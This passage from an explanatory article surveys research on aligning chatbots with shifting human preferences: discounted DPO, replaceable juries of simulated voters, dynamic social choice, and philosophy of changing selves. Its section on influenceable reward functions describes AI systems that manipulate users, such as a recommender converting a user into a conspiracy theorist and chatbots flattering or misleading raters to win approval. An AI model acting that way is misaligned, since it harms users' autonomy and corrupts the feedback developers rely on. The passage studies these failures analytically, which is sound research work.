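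$$L(r)=-\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,a_i)-r(x_i,a_i')\big)$$

Here x is the user's prompt, a is the answer the person chose, a′ is the one they rejected, t is when they compared them, and T is the present. With γ = 1, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. Non-stationary DPO replaces the reward with DPO's existing measure of how much more likely the trained chatbot is to give an answer than the reference model. A developer therefore only has to change the weight of each comparison, but needs to know when each comparison was made.

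The Borda theorem also applies to weighted comparisons. If every pair comes up equally often in each period, the fitted scores follow a Borda count in which people's old answers are counted as votes from a separate group, whose share of the total shrinks over time.

In one experiment, Son and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on comparisons spread over 100 time steps. One reward model chose the preferred answers before a certain step, and a different one chose them afterwards. The fine-tuned model was then tested on predicting the second reward model's choices. When the change came at step 81, only a fifth of the comparisons reflected the new preferences. Discounting older comparisons with γ = 0.95 gave that fifth about 65 per cent of the total weight, enough to outweigh the rest. Ordinary DPO gave it 20 per cent and mostly learned the old preferences if the two reward models disagreed on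 nearly every pair. Discounting raised accuracy by as much as 20 percentage points in such cases, and did not lower it when preferences hadn't changed.

In another test, the data shifted gradually from American survey answers to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. Discounting was over 60 per cent accurate, compared with about 55 per cent for ordinary DPO. Adding the date to the prompt made no meaningful difference.

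All of this drift was artificial, and γ can be hard to choose in practice. At γ = 0.95, outdated comparisons would still have most of the weight for the first 13 steps after a sudden change. In one set of experiments, Son and colleagues calculated γ from the date of the change, which a developer wouldn't know in advance. But in a simpler simulation, the final accuracy hardly varied for γ between 0.5 and 0.9. A sliding window did about as well there but needed more training steps.

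Son and colleagues also prove a guarantee for linear reward functions. They assume that the comparisons cover all the features, that every time step supplies some data, and that the total movement of the weights θ has a known limit B:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\|\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\|\le B$$

The weights may move gradually or all at once. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the trained chatbot's expected reward falls short of the best possible by at most an amount proportional to d√B/n^(1/4), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons. Without drift, such bounds typically shrink in proportion to 1/√n. If B stays the same, halving the bound takes 16 times as much data with drift, compared with four times as much without it.

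If preferences keep drifting at a steady rate, however, B and n both grow in proportion to the length of the history, and the bound gets worse as the history gets longer. Likewise, in the polling example, surveys from ten years ago don't help, however many there are, so the pollster needs more answers per year.

### Replacing the jurors

Discounting requires the developer to retrain the chatbot whenever preferences change. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, by Rachel Freedman, describes a cheaper update that keeps the chatbot and replaces the people whose predicted votes choose between its answers. Freedman is concerned about value lock-in. For example, a widely used AI built in 1956 with the values of its time might still be holding society to those values today.

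The system uses low-rank reward modelling with basis functions that stay fixed. When values may have changed, new participants answer a small selection of the original comparison questions, and the system fits weights for each participant. These participants then join the pool of possible jurors. For each decision, the chatbot drafts several answers, the jurors' models rank them, and a voting rule picks the winner.

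Freedman tested the system on simulated people from the past because nobody has comparisons from the future. The basis functions are six moral concerns from a psychological questionnaire: care, equality, proportionality (reward according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. Claude Opus 5 wrote answers to moral questions and rated each answer from −2 to 2 on every concern. Each simulated person has six weights, drawn at random around averages that Freedman chose by hand.

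Traditionalists make up three quarters of the 16th-century population and half of the 20th-century one, and reformists and liberals make up the rest. The 21st-century population is 70 per cent progressive and 30 per cent conservative. Each person made 20 noisy comparisons. The fitted weights ordered pairs of new answers the same way as the person's true weights 86 to 91 per cent of the time.

One question asked whether women should have the same legal and political rights as men. Freedman's averages and ratings imply these utilities for typical members of four groups:

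| Answer | 16th-century traditionalist | 20th-century traditionalist | 20th-century liberal | 21st-century progressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No, because men should rule the household and the state | 7.2 | 4.2 | −1.0 | −3.6 |
| Gradual voting rights, earned by women's work in the war | 3.1 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| Yes, the same rights without conditions | −4.0 | −1.2 | 2.9 | 5.1 |

Freedman drew 200 juries with ten people from each century. Plurality and instant-runoff voting most often picked the refusal, while the Borda count and Copeland's rule most often picked the compromise of gradual voting rights. About 12 of the 30 jurors were traditionalists who put the refusal first, and the others split their first choices. The compromise did better under Borda and Copeland because both rules also count lower rankings.

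For juries from a single century, all four voting rules had the same most frequent winner in seven of nine cases across three questions, compared with one of three for the mixed juries. The voting rule may therefore matter most when a jury spans a period of rapid change. But the test used just three questions and invented voters, and Freedman points out that a homogeneous jury's choices largely follow from the hand-picked weights.

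For regular updates, Freedman proposes a sliding-window jury. At each time step, N new jurors join, and those who joined ω or more steps ago leave. Doubling all of a person's weights doesn't change their ranking, so each juror can be represented by a direction, as in Ge and colleagues' model. Freedman measures the gap between the jury and the current population by the Wasserstein distance between their distributions of directions. If the population moves by at most δ per step, then

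$$W(\hat\mu_t,\mu_t)\ \le\ \frac{1}{\omega N}\sum_j\|\hat u_j-u_j\|\;+\;W(\tilde\mu_t,\bar\mu_t)\;+\;\frac{(\omega-1)\,\delta}{2}$$

The left side contains the distributions of the jurors' fitted directions and of the current population's directions. The first term on the right is the average error in a juror's fitted direction û relative to the true direction u. Asking each juror more questions reduces this error, but recruiting more jurors doesn't.

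The second term is the sampling error, the distance between the jurors' true directions and those of the population averaged over the window. Freedman expects it to shrink very slowly as jurors are added. With six basis functions, halving it takes about 32 times as many. The last term is the lag from the polling example.

This may be too pessimistic for a single decision, because estimating the share of people who prefer one answer to another takes far fewer jurors than estimating the whole distribution. But if the vote is close, even a small distance doesn't guarantee the right winner.

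### Values outside the fixed functions

The bound compares jurors with the best description of each person that the fixed basis functions allow, so it leaves out anything those functions can't express.

Suppose the basis functions cover only length and friendliness, and users then start to care about whether answers cite sources. In the comparison questions, answers with sources tend to be longer, so someone who cares only about sources will seem to like long answers. If the differences in length and sourcing are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, and friendliness is unrelated to either, the best model based on length and friendliness correctly predicts 67 per cent of this person's choices, however many comparisons they make. If the chatbot then learns to write long answers without sources, the model will cast this person's vote for those answers.

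Freedman's simulation contains a similar failure. Under all four voting rules, the 20th-century jury most often chose an answer saying that the state should punish witches. Few people in 20th-century Britain or America would have agreed, largely because they didn't believe in witchcraft. Six weights on moral concerns can't represent a change in what people believe to be true.

The experiment couldn't test how the system handles a new concern, because Freedman generated everyone's comparisons from the same six concerns that the models use. With real participants, a developer could withhold some comparisons and check whether the models predict them less accurately for new jurors than for earlier ones. But if the new jurors only answer questions from the original dataset, a new concern may never come up. The developer would have to write new questions and sometimes learn another basis function,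 which brings back some of the work that the system is designed to avoid.

### Systems that change what people want

Discounting and new jurors both make the learned function follow a change in preferences, which is risky if the system itself caused the change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem by extending the Markov decision process, the standard model of a series of decisions. In the standard model, a system in some state takes an action and receives a reward, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the action.

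Carroll and colleagues model the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes whatever affects their judgement, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can move the person from one state to another. One version of the person may judge an action good while another judges it bad, so the designer has to choose which version's judgement to use.

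In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them and rates the first exposure at −100. It turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further exposure at +100. If doing nothing is worth 0, three steps of exposure have these totals:

| Whose judgement counts | Total for three exposures |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
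| Bob's at the start | −300 |
| Bob's at the end | 300 |

A system that maximises Bob's approval at each moment will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. According to Carroll and colleagues, recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective. They liken standard RLHF to the objective in the last row, because people judge a chatbot's answer after reading it, by which time it may have flattered or misled them. Letting the initial Bob decide protects him here, but if he had started as a conspiracy theorist, the same objective would keep him one, even if he later had doubts.

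Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Can reward changing people so that they are easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores all earlier objections to being changed |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in early preferences |
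| Natural shifts reward | The person's as it would have developed without the system | Can still cause harmful influence, and doesn't let the system improve on that development |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system may not alter how it develops | May leave little to do except nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Ignores long-term harm |
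| Privileged reward | That of one version of the person | The designer has to choose the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version must find the system at least as good as doing nothing | May leave nothing to do |

The first three objectives (the natural shifts, myopic and privileged rewards) can all permit influence that people don't want. In one of the paper's examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that follows his initial preferences will push him into that life and keep him there.

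A system that plans only one step ahead would not convert Bob, but it would favour clickbait, which people click on now and resent later. Planning further ahead lets the system account for the resulting loss of trust, but it also gives a conversion like Bob's more time to increase the total reward. Carroll and colleagues prove, for a simple class of cases, that a system maximising real-time reward will always influence people if doing so permanently raises the average reward and the system plans far enough ahead.

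The constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid these harms but are often too cautious. ParetoUD considers only policies that every reachable version of the person finds at least as good as the system doing nothing. Among these, it picks one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. For Bob, only doing nothing qualifies. That is a good result for him, but a tutor or a therapy chatbot is supposed to change people, and any one version of the person can veto the change.

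Good and bad influence can look the same in the formal model. The numbers that describe bad influence could also describe someone who dislikes classical music until a patient teacher changes their mind. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers have to make a moral judgement about which preference changes are legitimate.

Updating a group's data can make the problem worse. If a chatbot persuades its users of something, a sliding-window jury will gradually fill with people it has persuaded, and discounting older answers will give their recent ones the most weight. A developer could test for this influence by randomly withholding the chatbot from some people and comparing how their preferences and those of users change over time. This would show roughly how much the chatbot changed people's preferences, but not whether the change was good.

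### Collective decisions that change preferences

A group's decisions can also change its members' preferences. Parkes and Procaccia (2013), in *Dynamic Social Choice with Evolving Preferences*, give the example of MoveOn, an American online advocacy group that then had over five million members. When MoveOn campaigns for a cause, its members' preferences about the next cause may change.

They model this as a Markov decision process in which the state is the group's whole preference profile and the action is the option it chooses. Each member's next ranking depends, with some randomness, on their current ranking and on the choice. A policy assigns an option to every possible profile, so a policy is a social choice function. The best policy maximises total reward, with later rewards counting for less. Its value V satisfies

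$$V(s)=\max_a\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big]$$

where R(s, a) is the reward for choosing option a under profile s, and P gives the probability of each next profile s′. Here γ discounts the future, whereas in Son and colleagues' method it discounts the past.

Suppose 55 per cent of a group prefer A to B, and the reward is the share of members who support the chosen option. Choosing A changes nobody's mind, but each time the group chooses B, every supporter of A has a 20 per cent chance of switching. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, always choosing A earns a total discounted reward of 0.55/(1 − 0.9), or 5.5. Always choosing B earns 10 − 0.55/(1 − 0.72), or about 8.0. The best policy therefore overrules the majority until most members prefer B, much as the recommender system does with Bob.

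Parkes and Procaccia prevent such results by imposing voting axioms on the policy. If the policy has to choose the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, it must choose A, and the group never finds out how much it would have liked B. This protects the current majority from manipulation, but it rules out changes that members would later welcome for good reasons. The designer can also still steer the group whenever there is no Condorcet winner.

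The number of possible profiles makes the calculation hard. With three options and 100 people, there are 6¹⁰⁰ profiles, or about 10⁷⁸. If everybody's preferences change according to the same probabilities and the reward doesn't depend on who holds which ranking, only the number of people with each ranking matters, which leaves about 97 million cases.

Parkes and Procaccia prove that the time needed to find the best policy grows only polynomially with group size when the numbers of options and member types are fixed. This remains true when the policy must satisfy axioms such as Pareto optimality and Condorcet consistency, which restrict the choice for each profile separately. But polynomial growth can still be fast. With MoveOn's five million members and three causes, there would be about 10³¹ cases even with a single type of member.

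The designer also needs to know how each choice will change people's preferences. *Social Choice with Changing Preferences* (2020) likewise assumes the planner has this information. Learning it would take repeated surveys of the same people after different decisions, and most groups have far less data than that.

### Past, present or future preferences?

The question of whose judgement counts also comes up when one person makes a decision with lasting effects. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) considers Aneri, who can become a conservation officer or join the police. She now values self-direction slightly less than conformity, and police work would frustrate her, but she expects the job to make her value conformity more. She would then be slightly happier in the police than her present self would be in conservation.

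Pettigrew treats a person as a group made up of past, present and future selves, and the present self decides on the group's behalf. It should choose the option a with the highest value of

$$EU(a)=\sum_s P(s\mid a)\sum_i \alpha_i\,U_i(a,s)$$

P represents the present self's beliefs about what will happen if it chooses a, U_i is the utility function of self i, and α_i is that self's weight. The utilities and weights can differ between possible futures, because a choice can determine which selves come to exist.

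Bob's first self rates the three exposures at −300 in total, and each of his two later selves rates them at +300. With equal weights, the formula gives an average of +100, which favours converting him. If his first self has more than half the weight, the average is negative. Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to selves that have closer psychological connections to the present self or share more of its values, which would favour leaving Bob alone. As with Harsanyi's theorem, the result still depends on the weights and on a common scale for different selves' utilities.

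People's later approval of a change in their preferences isn't enough to justify it. Pettigrew argues that "I'll be glad I did it" is bad reasoning because it relies on how one future self would rate both options. On this view, the right approach is to compare how the self produced by each option would rate its own situation. *Nudging for changing selves* discusses the same problem for nudges, which are meant to steer people's choices without forcing them. People may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values. Similarly, users may be satisfied with a chatbot only because it changed their values, which could mislead its developer.

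Past preferences may count too. Pettigrew gives the example of Blandine, who spent years practising and studying to become a musician but now wants to be a physicist. Her university place depends partly on those earlier efforts. Pettigrew argues that she may give some weight to what her past selves wanted, and that people sometimes have a duty to do so when they have justly benefited from an earlier self's sacrifices. One objection comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who pointed out that someone who throws books into your house can't then demand payment. Pettigrew replies that almost every political system relies on some enforceable duties that people never agreed to.

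A pollster uses last year's answers as evidence about opinion today, and could discard them if everyone answered again. A pension fund, however, might still have to honour what its members wanted when they joined, even if it knew exactly what its current members want. The fund's future members can have an equally strong claim, since they will live with the decision for longest. But nobody can survey them yet, and the decision may affect what they come to want.
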